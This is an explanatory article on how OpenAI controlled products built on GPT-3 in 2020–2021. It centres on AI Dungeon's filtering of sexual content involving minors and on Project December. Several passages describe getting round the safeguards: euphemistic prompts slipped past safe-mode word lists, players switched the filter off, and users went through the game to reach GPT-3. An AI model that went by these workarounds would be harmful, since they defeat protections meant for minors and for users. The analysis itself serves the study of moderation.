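# How OpenAI policed AI Dungeon and Project December in 2021

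## How OpenAI controlled what was built on GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021

In 2021 OpenAI intervened against two products that outsiders had built on its language model GPT-3. Some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude, were generating sexual stories involving children, and OpenAI told Latitude to stop this. The other product was Project December, a website where people could design their own chatbots, made by the independent game developer Jason Rohrer. OpenAI cut off Project December because it feared misuse, Futurism reported at the time. AI Dungeon stayed on GPT-3, but Latitude changed the game under threat of a shutdown. Latitude later wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that this risk had been real.

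OpenAI started to assemble the rules and powers behind both decisions in June 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API. A developer's software sent text to this interface and got text back, but the developer never had a copy of the model.

### From a prompt to a product

A language model continues text. Software splits the input text, called the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes how probable each possible token is as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again until the continuation is long enough. The prompt can also set the task. If a prompt gives GPT-3 three customer complaints, each followed by the name of a department, and then a fourth complaint with nothing after it, the most likely continuation is the name of a department. OpenAI (2020) described this in its announcement *OpenAI API* as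 a way to "program" the model with a few examples, and said that success varied with the complexity of the task.

Developers could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. Unlike a prompt, which steers only one continuation, fine-tuning changes the model's own numbers, so everything it writes afterwards leans towards the style and subject matter of those texts. Latitude fine-tuned a model for AI Dungeon, and the texts it chose caused problems for the company in 2021.

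A product of this kind involves three parties. The provider, OpenAI, runs the model and sells access to it. The operators, Latitude and Rohrer, build products on it. The users play the game or talk to the chatbot. When a user types a line, the operator's software usually adds text of its own, such as the story so far or a description of the chatbot's character, and sends everything to the provider. The provider runs the model and returns a continuation, which the operator can show, alter or drop. The provider receives the text but normally has no dealings with the users, so OpenAI had to go through Latitude to change what AI Dungeon players could do.

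### Why OpenAI sold access instead of releasing the model

OpenAI had made GPT-2 open source by the end of 2019, so anyone could download and run it. It kept GPT-3, the successor, on its own servers and sold access through an API, for three reasons. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that an open release would mostly have helped big companies, whereas smaller businesses could afford an API. Third, an API let OpenAI respond to misuse. OpenAI argued that it is hard to predict what people will build on a model, and that an API provider can start with narrow access, widen it over time, and withdraw it if a harmful application turns up, which is impossible with an open-source model.

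That last reason mattered for both AI Dungeon and Project December. According to the scholarly essay *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, both ran on GPT-2 as well as GPT-3. OpenAI could end the operators' use of GPT-3 whenever it chose, but it had no means of taking GPT-2 back. The operators also could not easily buy the same technology elsewhere, because OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to it, as Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) recounts.

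Commercial interests, however, give a provider some reason to accept operators. A provider that earns part of its income from operators' fees loses money when it turns one away, and it also loses publicity if the product is popular. OpenAI's marketing material presented AI Dungeon as an example of what its technology could do.

### From the private beta to the production review

OpenAI's earliest control was choosing who could use GPT-3. It launched the API as a private beta, for which developers had to request access. *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that it had received tens of thousands of applications by September 2020. The companies that had tried the API before launch included the search firm Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet and Reddit. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* also lists Replika, which makes a companion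 chatbot. OpenAI's later rules made it very hard to get approval for that kind of product.

Developers in the beta could experiment with GPT-3, but they needed a production review, which OpenAI also called the pre-launch review, before opening a product to the public. In a thread started by a user called Cents on OpenAI's developer forum, an OpenAI employee explained that anyone serving the model's output to more than five people needed a review, even if those people were colleagues or beta testers. Another developer in the thread needed a review even though they wanted to use GPT-3 only to work out which musician a public comment was about, and no reader would see any generated text.

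OpenAI published the five questions that its reviewers asked:

- Is this a use that OpenAI currently supports?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the operator plan to address potential misuse?
- Who are the end users?

The application form, which OpenAI later replaced with a simpler one, asked applicants to describe the product in no more than five lines, state how much text a user could enter and the model could return, and list their safeguards. Applicants also sent a video of up to two minutes for each feature, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input so that reviewers could see how the product handled it. OpenAI promised to reply, typically within two business days, with an approval, a request for more information, or a refusal. It also gave each product a token quota, which limited how much a newly approved product could grow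 before OpenAI reviewed it again.

In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked whether reviewers cared more about safety than about how original or compelling an idea was. An OpenAI employee confirmed that safety was the main purpose of the review, and said that the company tried to give refused applicants feedback so that they could change the product and apply again.

OpenAI had many applicants, and its check was quick, fairly light and reliant on the operator's own account. OpenAI sensibly required the video to include an inappropriate input, but the operator chose that input, and two minutes of video cannot show what thousands of strangers will type over the following year. This matters little for a narrow product, because users can't do much with it, but for a game in which players can write anything, the check misses most of what matters.

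### Open-ended applications and insufficient guardrails

OpenAI built its review around the difference between open-ended and constrained applications. It called an application open-ended if it let people generate large amounts of customizable text, without friction, from arbitrary prompts, and it considered such applications especially prone to misuse. In a constrained application, the operator writes nearly all of the prompt and the user fills in a gap. For example, the user might enter a product name and the model would draft a description. In an open-ended application, the user in effect writes the prompt, and the operator rents out access to a largely unmodified model.

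OpenAI listed ways an operator could make a product more constrained. A person could check the text before it went out. The operator could restrict who used the product, limit the topics, or cap the length of inputs and outputs. Software could filter or otherwise process the output, and the operator could monitor use while the product was running.

Some of these controls were guesses. OpenAI had limited the length of generated text because it feared that propagandists would use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, but it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that a pilot study of long texts had found these limits had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI also conceded that it had prepared for the misuse it expected, above all political disinformation, and had then encountered other kinds, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play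 of racist fantasies. It had been slower to act on kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

OpenAI backed these controls with the power to terminate access. In its June 2020 announcement, it said it would do so for "obviously harmful" uses such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking a grass-roots campaign). Its FAQ, as updated on 18 September 2020, extended this to uses that caused, or were meant to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm, and to applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users".

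That last ground is the important one for 2021. Under it, an operator with no bad intentions could lose GPT-3 because of what its users did, or because of what the product would let them do. OpenAI did not say what counted as "insufficient", so an operator could not know in advance whether its guardrails were enough. There is a case for this vagueness, since OpenAI admitted that it could not foresee how people would use the model, and a precise rule would have covered only the abuses it had already thought of. But the vagueness put the risk on operators, who could pass the review and still not know whether they would keep access.

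### The use-case guidelines and the rule on chatbots

OpenAI's use-case guidelines gave more detail on which kinds of product developers could build. Tingiris (2021), in the developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3*, advised reading them carefully before putting much time into an app, and warned that developers couldn't be sure OpenAI would allow an app until it had reviewed it. OpenAI sorted products roughly into those it would almost always approve, those it judged case by case, and those it disallowed.

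OpenAI changed its rules several times in 2021, while people were building on GPT-3. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records that in February the company clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts, in March it added detailed requirements for the products it judged case by case, and in August it added material on code generation. It added content guidelines, on what text the model should not produce, only in November, when it also renamed the document. So when OpenAI intervened over AI Dungeon and Project December that year, its published guidelines still dealt mainly with kinds of product, an approach better suited to a review before launch than to a dispute about what particular users have written inside a running product.

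OpenAI had separate rules for chatbots, which developers quoted at length in the forum thread *Safety guidance*. It did not allow flirtatious, romantic or sexual chatbots. It occasionally approved bots for social conversation that did not aim at companionship, if the operator had extremely strong controls, such as a reliable way to keep the conversation to a few named topics. General friendship bots, which could talk about anything, were "subject to the very high bar".

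Even OpenAI's staff did not describe that bar consistently. The thread began when a developer building an open-ended chatbot called Raven asked about conversations with children. An OpenAI employee replied that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". A second developer asked whether that was literally true or the bar was just very high, and somebody pasted in the written rule, under which approval was possible. The employee then said that the bar would be high, because the operator would have to keep a bot that could discuss any subject from ever entering a harmful or unsafe conversation. Hardly anyone could have met that condition with the tools of 2021, so the two answers may not have differed much in practice, but the difference mattered to a developer deciding whether to spend six months on a product.

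OpenAI gave its reasons in another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, after a developer complained that the rules seemed arbitrary and that a change had ruled out his application halfway through development. OpenAI said a chatbot might give false information to someone in a medical emergency, persuade people to believe harmful things about a group, encourage self-harm or gambling, or incite violence. It might also cause physical damage if an operator connected it to machinery. OpenAI meant to reduce these risks by limiting chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose".

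The developer objected that a chatbot playing a character in a game would not mislead anyone about a medical emergency, yet the restrictions took no account of the setting. He also said that nothing on the list explained the ban on romance, which he attributed to OpenAI's fear of bad publicity. Another participant gave an example in favor of restrictions. His team had built a general-knowledge bot for their own amusement, without a content filter. It answered questions about Hawaii well, but then told him that using a racist slur was not racist.

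The complaint about romance is partly justified. None of the listed risks is specific to flirtation, and the closest, distress to an individual, also applies to many conversations that OpenAI allowed. OpenAI's definition of safety, which Tingiris quotes, does include psychological and social harm. Someone could reasonably argue that a romantic bot creates a kind of dependence that a homework helper does not, but OpenAI did not make that argument in its reply. The point about games is also partly justified, though less than the developer thought. Presenting text as fiction makes false information mostly harmless, but it does not address the risks of hateful or sexual text, and AI Dungeon ran into trouble over sexual text.

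### The first content filter

OpenAI's main technical safeguard for operators was a content filter that worked much like GPT-3 itself. Developers who copied the method from OpenAI's documentation posted their code in *Content-Filter JS code*, which shows each step.

The operator's software put a finished piece of text into a short template, with a marker before it and the word "Label:" after it. It sent this prompt to a model called content-filter-alpha, which returned a single token, 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. The settings made the model always return its most probable answer. The software also received the log probabilities of the most likely answers, which showed how certain the classification was.

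The software was to accept a label of 0 (safe) or 1 (sensitive) as returned by the filter. It was to accept a 2 (unsafe) only if that label's log-probability was above −0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. Otherwise, it was to use whichever of the other two labels was more likely. For example, if the filter gave a paragraph a 60% chance of being unsafe, 25% of being sensitive and 15% of being safe, the filter would return 2, but the software would record the text as sensitive. If the filter returned anything other than the three digits, the software was to treat the text as unsafe.

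OpenAI's documentation, which an employee quoted to Cosmin in *Other languages and unsafe completions*, generally recommended that operators not show users any text the filter labeled 2. At some point filtering became a requirement, and a developer in *Applying the content filter* cites a rule that he must use the filter to prevent unsafe completions. He had misread the instructions, thinking that the one-token setting applied to his product and would limit it to one word at a time, and he wondered whether to ask for an exemption. Operators had to build the filter in themselves, and some were not programmers.

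OpenAI told Giada, in *How does the content filter work?*, that it had built the filter to err on the side of caution, and users reported false positives, harmless texts that the filter flagged. One came from Cosmin, who was writing in Romanian, where the word for "how" is spelled like an English sexual term. Another came from Osho, in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, who had generated a list of animals, from bee to coyote, that the filter labelled 2. The label's log-probability was −0.35437, or about 70.16%, just above the threshold of 70.12%. An OpenAI employee told Osho that the list was "good to go", but the employee had read the threshold backwards. Another user pointed out that a value above the threshold meant the list counted as unsafe under OpenAI's procedure.

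A more serious limitation was that the filter's labels were too broad. According to one developer's code, a label of 2 covered profanity, hateful language, material unsuitable for work, and text that portrays groups of people in a harmful way. Sexual content therefore got the same label as slurs and swearing, and an operator could block all of it or none of it. The filter had no separate label for sexual content involving minors, so an operator that allowed erotica between adults could not use the label to identify the forbidden content.

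### A service bot and an open-ended chatbot

Two hypothetical products show how OpenAI used these criteria to sort applications. A furniture shop uses the first to answer customers' questions about delivery, returns and wood care. The second is a website where users describe any character they like and talk to it for as long as they like.

| Review question | The shop's service bot | The open-ended chatbot |
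|---|---|---|
| Supported use? | Yes, it has a clear business purpose | At best an exception; not at all if the character flirts |
| How open-ended? | Three topics, with answers from a fixed file | Any topic and any character |
| How risky? | A customer gets a wrong delivery date | False medical advice, distress, hateful or sexual text |
| Plan against misuse? | Topic limits, short answers, the content filter, a handover to staff | The content filter on every reply |
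| Who are the users? | Customers with an order number | Anyone who signs up |

OpenAI would very probably have approved the service bot. It closely resembles the sample application in Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, which answers questions only from a file that the developer supplies. Tingiris puts that application in the "almost-always approvable" class but cautions that this doesn't guarantee approval.

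The chatbot fails on nearly every point, and its operator has no easy way to fix it. The filter would catch a slur but miss calm, polite and wrong advice about chest pains, because it classified text by how offensive it was and did not check whether it was true. To satisfy OpenAI, the operator would have to restrict the topics or set the characters in advance, and either change would remove some of what users came for. A safe design for the service bot is mostly also a useful one, but the chatbot's operator has to choose between a product that OpenAI might approve and the one it wanted to make.

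AI Dungeon had most of the features in the right-hand column. According to Wired, it gave players relatively unconstrained access to OpenAI's technology. By the published criteria, it should have been among the hardest products to approve, but OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 and exempted it from the content filter most other customers had to use.

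## AI Dungeon before the filter, December 2019 to April 2021

Nick Walton, a computer science student at Brigham Young University, built the first AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers, and he wanted a computer to act as the dungeon master, who narrates the world and decides what happens when a player tries something unexpected. According to *2019*, an essay in the series 50 Years of Text Games, he released the game on 15 April 2019 and a few thousand people tried it.

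This version gave players little freedom, since they picked their actions from a menu. Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019) explains that Walton had written the opening sentences and the verb that began each option. A small GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) generated the rest. The stories were barely coherent, and one menu included an attack with a slice of bread.

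### Growth and the move to GPT-3

In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Walton rebuilt the game on it, replaced the menu with a text box, and published it on 5 December as AI Dungeon 2. Players could now attempt any action they could describe, as he promised in the AI Dungeon (2019) launch post.

The launch nearly bankrupted the project. People played through Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, and every new session copied about five gigabytes of model files, which cost the host 30 or 40 cents. A laboratory at Walton's university was paying, and the bill reached $50,000 in three days. Walton took the game offline and worked with fans to share the files directly between players, so that people with powerful enough computers could run it at home. He also founded Latitude with his brother Alan to build a commercial version.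 Neither Latitude nor OpenAI received the text of games run at home, so they could not control what those players wrote.

Walton told 50 Years of Text Games that AI Dungeon had 100,000 players within a week. Utah Business also gives that number for the first week, while Wired gives only the month, December 2019. Utah Business says the game passed a million players six weeks later, which fits the February 2020 date in 50 Years of Text Games.

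Figures for regular players are harder to reconcile. In August 2020 Walton claimed more than a million monthly active users and 18.5 million adventures, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). In spring 2021 OpenAI's website listed more than 20,000 players a day. A million monthly users would average at least 33,000 a day, so either the audience had shrunk or the two companies were counting different things. Either way, the game had too many players for a small startup to supervise by reading their stories.

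Latitude added GPT-3 to AI Dungeon in July 2020, according to Wired (50 Years of Text Games says June). It called its version Dragon and sold it to paying subscribers. Walton wrote in the announcement that Latitude had worked with OpenAI for several weeks before the launch, including on comparison tests with players and fine-tuning on the game's data. He said Dragon could keep a story coherent for hundreds of actions.

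It is less clear which model free players used. The essay *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* describes Griffin, the free model, as GPT-2, but Walton wrote on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020) that "basically the entire game runs on GPT-3". He was answering a subscriber who had paid for Dragon, so he may have meant only the paid version. The difference matters because OpenAI could withdraw GPT-3 but not GPT-2.

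### One turn of the game

A turn starts when the player types something. In "Do" mode, if the player types "open the cupboard", the software adds "You open the cupboard", preceded by a small arrow, to the end of the story. In "Story" mode, the player writes narration and the software adds it unchanged.

The software then assembled a prompt from the new line and the recent story. The first version sent only the opening, the last block of text and the last action. On the larger GPT-2, the game sent the opening and the previous ten inputs, according to *Here Be Dragons*. *50 Years of Text Games* describes a later version that sent the last eight exchanges. With GPT-3, Walton said, Latitude used only about the last 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A character's name or age could therefore drop out of the prompt after a few pages, so players could pin facts for the software to include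 every time.

The model continued the prompt. Latitude's software stopped it from using certain tokens, partly to make the text safer, and tidied the result, for example by cutting off unfinished sentences. The player could then accept the new passage, edit it, undo it, or press "retry" to get another. Whatever text remained became part of the story, and so part of the next prompt.

Suppose a story opens with a lighthouse keeper, and the player types that the keeper checks the lamp. The model writes that the lamp is out and that a grey cat is sitting behind it with a key tied to its collar. The player had not thought of a cat, but she likes it and types "take the key". The next prompt contains the cat and the key, so the model continues with a locked cellar that has a skeleton inside. The player presses retry until the cellar contains a piano instead, and then changes "piano" to "organ" by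 hand.

The model wrote nearly every word about that cellar, but the player took the key, rejected the skeleton and chose the instrument. The cellar would not have appeared without a cat that she did not invent. The finished text shows little of this. The arrow marks what she typed in "Do" mode, but a sentence she added in "Story" mode looks just like one from the model, and so does a sentence she edited. Latitude's later help page, *Playing AI Dungeon*, also uses the word "Action" for a block of text from either the player or the model.

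Latitude later banned people over what their stories contained, so it mattered whether the player or the model had introduced the forbidden material. A moderator who reads only the finished text cannot reliably tell whether a player steered the story towards a forbidden scene or got it unasked and failed to delete it. A record of every input, edit and retry would settle many of these cases, but not those in which the scene developed gradually from both the player's inputs and the model's output.

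The loop also made unwanted material persist. The model continued whatever text it received, so a suggestive sentence left in the story made another more likely, and that one then became part of the next prompt. Players could stop this with the undo button if they acted early.

Latitude had few places to intervene because GPT-2 and GPT-3 kept no list of characters and their properties. In an ordinary game, a developer can use such a list to mark a character as a child and rule out certain actions. 50 Years of Text Games explains that most of Latitude's improvements either added text to the prompt or examined the output. By late 2020, Latitude was using a second model to detect completed quests in players' stories. This gave it some experience classifying story text by machine, although a completed quest is much easier to recognise than a sexual scene with a minor in it.

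### Two sources of unwanted sexual text

Players asked for much of the sexual text in AI Dungeon, but some appeared when they hadn't asked for it. Latitude later traced this unrequested text to its own fine-tuning data and to OpenAI's base model, which was GPT-3 before Latitude trained it further.

Walton had taken the original fine-tuning data from chooseyourstory.com, a website where people publish interactive stories. mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an “Infinite” Text-Based Adventure Game* quotes his description of this from a university blog, and *Here Be Dragons* gives the size of the data as 30 megabytes. According to Walton's instructions for repeating the process, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he stored each story as a tree, in which every action led to a result and every result to further actions. He then used a script to turn the trees into one long text file. A model trained on this file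 learns to follow a player's action with a description of what happens next.

The thirty megabytes of fine-tuning data came to around five million words. GPT-2 had learned from more than 40 gigabytes of web pages, over a thousand times as much, but a small set of texts can still have a large effect when a model trains on it last and all of it has the same form. Some writers at ChooseYourStory were upset to find their stories, which Walton had copied without asking them, in a public account on the code-sharing site GitHub. They later noticed that their characters' names came up suspiciously often in AI Dungeon, a sign that details from the fine-tuning data were carrying over. Sexual themes could carry over in the same way.

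Community members eventually found what Latitude called "unsafe data" in the fine-tuning set. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude admits that it should have screened the data better. The company removed the material and trained a new model, but unsafe text kept appearing in players' stories. Latitude says that it then found unsafe data in the base model too, and that some of the players it banned had not written the unsafe text.

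Latitude had a reason to share the blame, since it had changed its main provider by the time it published this account. It also does not explain how it made the discovery. Latitude used the model through an API and could not inspect the training data, so it probably inferred the problem from the model's output or learned of it from OpenAI. The claim is still plausible. OpenAI had trained its models on billions of words from the web, including, as Wired notes, parts unsuitable for minors, and the retrained model's behaviour is what one would expect if the base model were part of the cause.

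How much each source contributed is unknown. Walton described the data for the GPT-3 version only as text adventures and "AI Dungeon data", so it may not have been the same 30 megabytes. Latitude could clean its own data and retrain, and it did, but only OpenAI could change the base model.

### Complaints and partial fixes

Some players complained that when they tried to travel by mounting a dragon, the game took "mount" in a sexual sense. Within days of the December 2019 launch, Walton wrote on the game's official Reddit forum that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and that the company was working on a filter. In the game's first months, players also reported online that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

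Many other players liked the sexual content. The official Reddit and Discord communities opened channels for it, and a veteran player told Wired that the game became noticeably more inventive with explicit themes after the move to GPT-3. Latitude would not say how common sexual stories were, but one player's later analysis of a large sample classed nearly a third as sexual. A crude ban on sexual text would have driven away paying customers as well as curbing abuse, so the company had a commercial reason to be careful.

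Latitude's main answer was "safe mode", an optional setting that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. By the time Mitchell described it in his essay on the two products, it had three levels: strict, which restricted explicit text from both the player and the model; moderate, which let more of the player's text through; and off. According to Utah Business, safe mode was on by default. The magazine's reporter turned it off and started a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom, and the story soon turned graphic.

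Some players found that safe mode improved the erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. This is a predictable weakness of word lists, which can reject a blunt version of a scene but accept a metaphorical version of the same scene. The metaphorical version then enters the story and the next prompt, and the model continues in that style.

In 2020, players also noticed a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect", which Latitude later dropped. The filter did not change what happened in a story, and it would have garbled any story in which a character reported a rape to the police.

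Players could also flag inappropriate output with a button, and Latitude banned people when it learned that they had used the game to generate sexual content involving children. Wired places these bans before OpenAI's warning in April 2021 but gives no dates. Latitude says it became aware in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories. Both accounts can be true if the bans concerned a few private cases or took place in the first months of 2021. But by early 2021 players had been posting publicly about the problem for about a year, so Latitude had good reason to look for it sooner.

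This was partly because Latitude had a different goal. In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that the amount of pornographic content was unexpected and that the company was working on ways to constrain the model. He also said that Latitude did not intend to police players' stories, but wanted to give people "the ability to avoid types of content they don't want". Safe mode suited that goal fairly well because it protected players from unwanted output, but players who wanted the forbidden content could turn it off.

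The Utah Business reporter thought that most of the pornographic text came from the model, even where a player had prompted it. This is probably right by word count, since a player might type five words and get a paragraph back. But word count is much weaker evidence of who was responsible, because some players asked for such a scene and others may have got a similar paragraph after asking about a dragon.

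### A showcase without OpenAI's filter

Meanwhile, OpenAI was promoting the game. It featured AI Dungeon in marketing material, and co-founder Greg Brockman cited it on a Deloitte podcast as an example of what people were building on GPT-3, describing it as an infinite dungeon. The game suited this purpose because it showed the model's range better than a tool for sorting customer complaints could, but that range also made it risky under OpenAI's own criteria for open-ended products.

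People also used the game to try out GPT-3. Few people had access to the API in the summer of 2020, and Walton remarked on Twitter that a number of people were using AI Dungeon to test the model's abilities. One user replied that they were seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 made with the game than with the official API. Walton considered the game a poor test because Latitude had fine-tuned the model and chosen settings to suit adventures. He also disclosed that, to prevent what he called "backdoor access", Latitude used GPT-2 for the first continuation of a player's custom opening and GPT-3 after that. This would have hindered anyone who wanted a single answer from GPT-3, but it did little to limit what players could write over the course of a story.

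OpenAI required most of its customers to use its content filter but exempted Latitude. Neither company has publicly explained the exemption. The most likely reason is that the filter would have ruined the game. Latitude later called OpenAI's filters too restrictive for AI Dungeon because they blocked sex and fantasy violence, both common in adventure stories. OpenAI also could not have limited the filter to sexual content involving minors, because the filter had no separate label for it.

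There was thus a reasonable case for not imposing this particular filter, but a much weaker one for leaving the game without a substitute. Before it let the game run on GPT-3, OpenAI could have asked for a narrower filter aimed at minors or for regular checks of a sample of stories. Neither Wired nor Latitude mentions any such condition. Once a player turned off safe mode, the only restriction on the model's output that Walton had described was the list of blocked tokens, which cannot identify a scene made up of ordinary words.

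In an article about products built on GPT-3, OpenAI said that it actively monitored for misuse and tested applications for weaknesses. It had many developers to watch, and the earliest complaints about AI Dungeon concerned GPT-2, which it had already released for free. But the complaints were public, the game was one of the best-known products built on its models, and someone at OpenAI would probably have found the problem by reading the players' forums for an afternoon. OpenAI said it discovered the stories in April 2021, through a new monitoring system.

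## AI Dungeon's filter and the players' revolt, April to August 2021

OpenAI and Latitude agree that some players were using AI Dungeon to generate sexual stories about children and that this had to stop. They disagree about who noticed first, whether a rule already forbade it, and what OpenAI told Latitude to do.

### Two accounts of the intervention

Within about a week of the filter's launch, OpenAI told Wired that it had discovered in April, through a new monitoring system, that some players were typing words that led the game to produce such stories. It said it had asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that moderating content was sometimes hard but that this case was clear. A spokesperson added that Latitude had previously been exempt from OpenAI's filtering technology but now had to use it.

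According to an account Latitude later published on AI Dungeon's help pages, it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing these stories and then opened talks with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI decided to change its content policy to prohibit the material. Latitude agreed with the prohibition, but had to either adopt OpenAI's filter or build its own in a very short time. It built its own because it considered OpenAI's too restrictive for the game.

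| | OpenAI's side | Latitude's side |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the stories? | OpenAI's monitoring system, in April 2021 | Latitude, in early 2021 |
| Who approached whom? | OpenAI asked for immediate action | Latitude opened the talks |
| Was the prohibition new? | No, the stories broke OpenAI's existing terms, according to Utah Business | Yes, OpenAI changed its content policy |
| Whose filter? | Latitude must use OpenAI's | Latitude could build its own or use OpenAI's |

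Latitude and OpenAI may disagree less about discovery than it seems. Latitude refers to stories that players had published, while OpenAI's monitoring presumably covered everything the game sent through the API, including private play. Latitude could have raised a few published stories with OpenAI in the winter before OpenAI found many more private ones in April. But reporting from the time supports OpenAI's account of what prompted the filter. Latitude's spokesperson told Wired in May 2021 that the company was working on "necessary changes" after OpenAI's warning, and the article doesn't mention Latitude approaching OpenAI earlier.

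Each side has a point about the prohibition. Utah Business reported that OpenAI had raised concerns about content that violated its terms of service, but OpenAI did not publish rules on what the model should not write until November 2021. Latitude may well have been hearing an explicit ban on this content for the first time. That would not have protected it, since OpenAI had already reserved the right to cut off any application with insufficient guardrails. The ban was not new to players either. Latitude had previously banned people for such stories, and in April it said the content violated its existing policies.

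The two accounts of the filter probably describe different moments. Latitude launched its own filter in April. OpenAI's filter was running on the game by August, because Latitude had by then written an update about player input that "triggers OpenAI's filter" (quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, 2021). Latitude's later account describes a choice between the two filters but does not explain how the company came to have both.

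### The unannounced test

Latitude switched its filter on for some or all players on Monday, 26 April, without telling them. Some people playing sexual stories began to get the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say". They suspected censorship, compared notes, and worked out that the message appeared in stories involving minors or bestiality.

In a blog post the next day, Latitude called the filter a test and admitted that the lack of warning had caught players and the community's volunteer moderators off guard. It wrote that the test was meant to prevent sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy content about characters who only appear to be minors. According to ActuIA, a French site that covers AI, Latitude also asked players to report inappropriate content themselves. It promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity. Screen Rant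 (2021) quotes the post's commitment to "freedom of thought and expression", which came directly before its statement of "zero tolerance" for sexual content involving minors.

Latitude also disclosed in the post that its staff would review stories the filter flagged. Many players had assumed that nobody read their private stories, and the review angered them at least as much as the filter did.

Players reacted quickly. They posted memes, announced that they were canceling their subscriptions, and gave the game bad reviews in the app stores. Its rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. The volunteers who ran an unofficial Discord server closed it for a while so they could sleep. NovelAI, a new competitor that used an open-source model outside OpenAI's control, gained more than 6,000 members on its Discord server in a few days, before it had a product.

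These numbers measure anger better than harm, because players were deliberately driving the rating down and joining a competitor's chat server takes little effort. Latitude made the anger worse by going quiet. In the first days, its chief executive, Nick Walton, answered questions from Vice for *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, and the company clarified some points on Discord. Three weeks later, Utah Business got no reply from Latitude and found that it had done nothing to address the complaints.

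### How a filter flags an 8-year-old laptop

The example players repeated most often was a sentence about a laptop that they said had set off the filter. TechSpot gives it as something like "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop".

Latitude did not publish the filter's rules. Techdirt describes it as a blocklist, Futurism as a ban on certain terms, and Latitude itself later called it a "simple filter solution" that it had executed poorly. The following procedure is therefore a reconstruction, but a filter of this kind would produce most of the errors that players reported:

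1. The software searches the text for anything on a list of terms that suggest a child, such as "boy", "kids", or a number below 18 followed by "year-old".
2. It searches the same text for anything on a second list, of sexual or suggestive terms.
3. If it finds a match on both lists, it flags the text.

In the laptop sentence, "8-year-old" matches the first list, and "turn on" could match the second. A reader can tell that the age describes the laptop and that turning it on means powering it up, but the software only checks whether the terms are present.

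Other reported errors fit the same pattern. One player told Vice that the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after a swear word. If the swear word was on the second list, any earlier word that suggested a child would have completed the match. In another of the player's stories, the game would not let a mother hug her children goodbye before work. A player quoted by TechSpot said the filter flagged a question about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy". The question mentions a boy but nothing sexual, so either the filter matched something earlier in the story or its lists were very broad.

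Latitude could have patched each error, for example with an exception for laptops, but players would soon have found the same problem with whisky, cars and houses. Requiring the two matches to be close together would have spared some innocent stories, but the filter would then have missed any scene in which a character's age appeared a page earlier.

Latitude's filter was already missing text it should have flagged. Vice saw screenshots of such text, and one player complained on Twitter that the model was still producing the forbidden material. Making a word filter stricter or looser can reduce either missed text or false alarms, but only by increasing the other. To reduce both, Latitude would have needed a classifier that considers context, and it says it did not have time to collect examples, label them by hand and test the result.

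It could still have tested the simple filter by recording what the filter would have flagged for a day or two, without blocking anybody. A sample of those records would have revealed errors like the one involving a laptop fairly quickly. Somebody would have had to read the sample, so the privacy complaint would have remained, but the test would have kept the worst errors away from players.

Other companies have also used word lists under pressure. In 2023, the image generator Midjourney banned words for the reproductive system, including "placenta" and "fallopian tubes", but allowed "liver" and "kidney" (MIT Technology Review, 2023). Its founder, David Holz, called the bans a stopgap while the company improved its AI, and said moderators adjusted them periodically.

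### Why most flags can be wrong even with a good filter

Even a much better filter would have had trouble with AI Dungeon, because nearly everything players wrote was permitted. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that players took 3 million actions a day and 1 in 10,000 broke the rule, making 300 violations. A filter that caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everything else would flag 270 violations and about 3,000 permitted actions each day.

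| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Permitted | about 3,000 | about 2,996,700 | 2,999,700 |

The filter raises about 3,270 flags a day, and only 270 of them, or about 8%, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that break the rule, *s* the share of violations that the filter catches, and *f* the share of permitted actions that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

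*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.0001, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.001, this gives 0.083. When *p*, the base rate, is very low, even a tiny error rate on permitted text produces more false flags than there are violations.

The formula also indicates that an operator should put more effort into avoiding wrong flags than into catching more violations. If the filter in the example caught every violation, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of permitted actions instead of 0.1%, the share would rise to 47%.

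If 0.1% of actions are wrongly flagged, a player who takes 100 actions a day would get about three wrong flags a month on average. But someone writing about a family would get many more than someone exploring an empty spaceship, who might never get one. This may help explain why some players found the game unusable while others saw little wrong with it.

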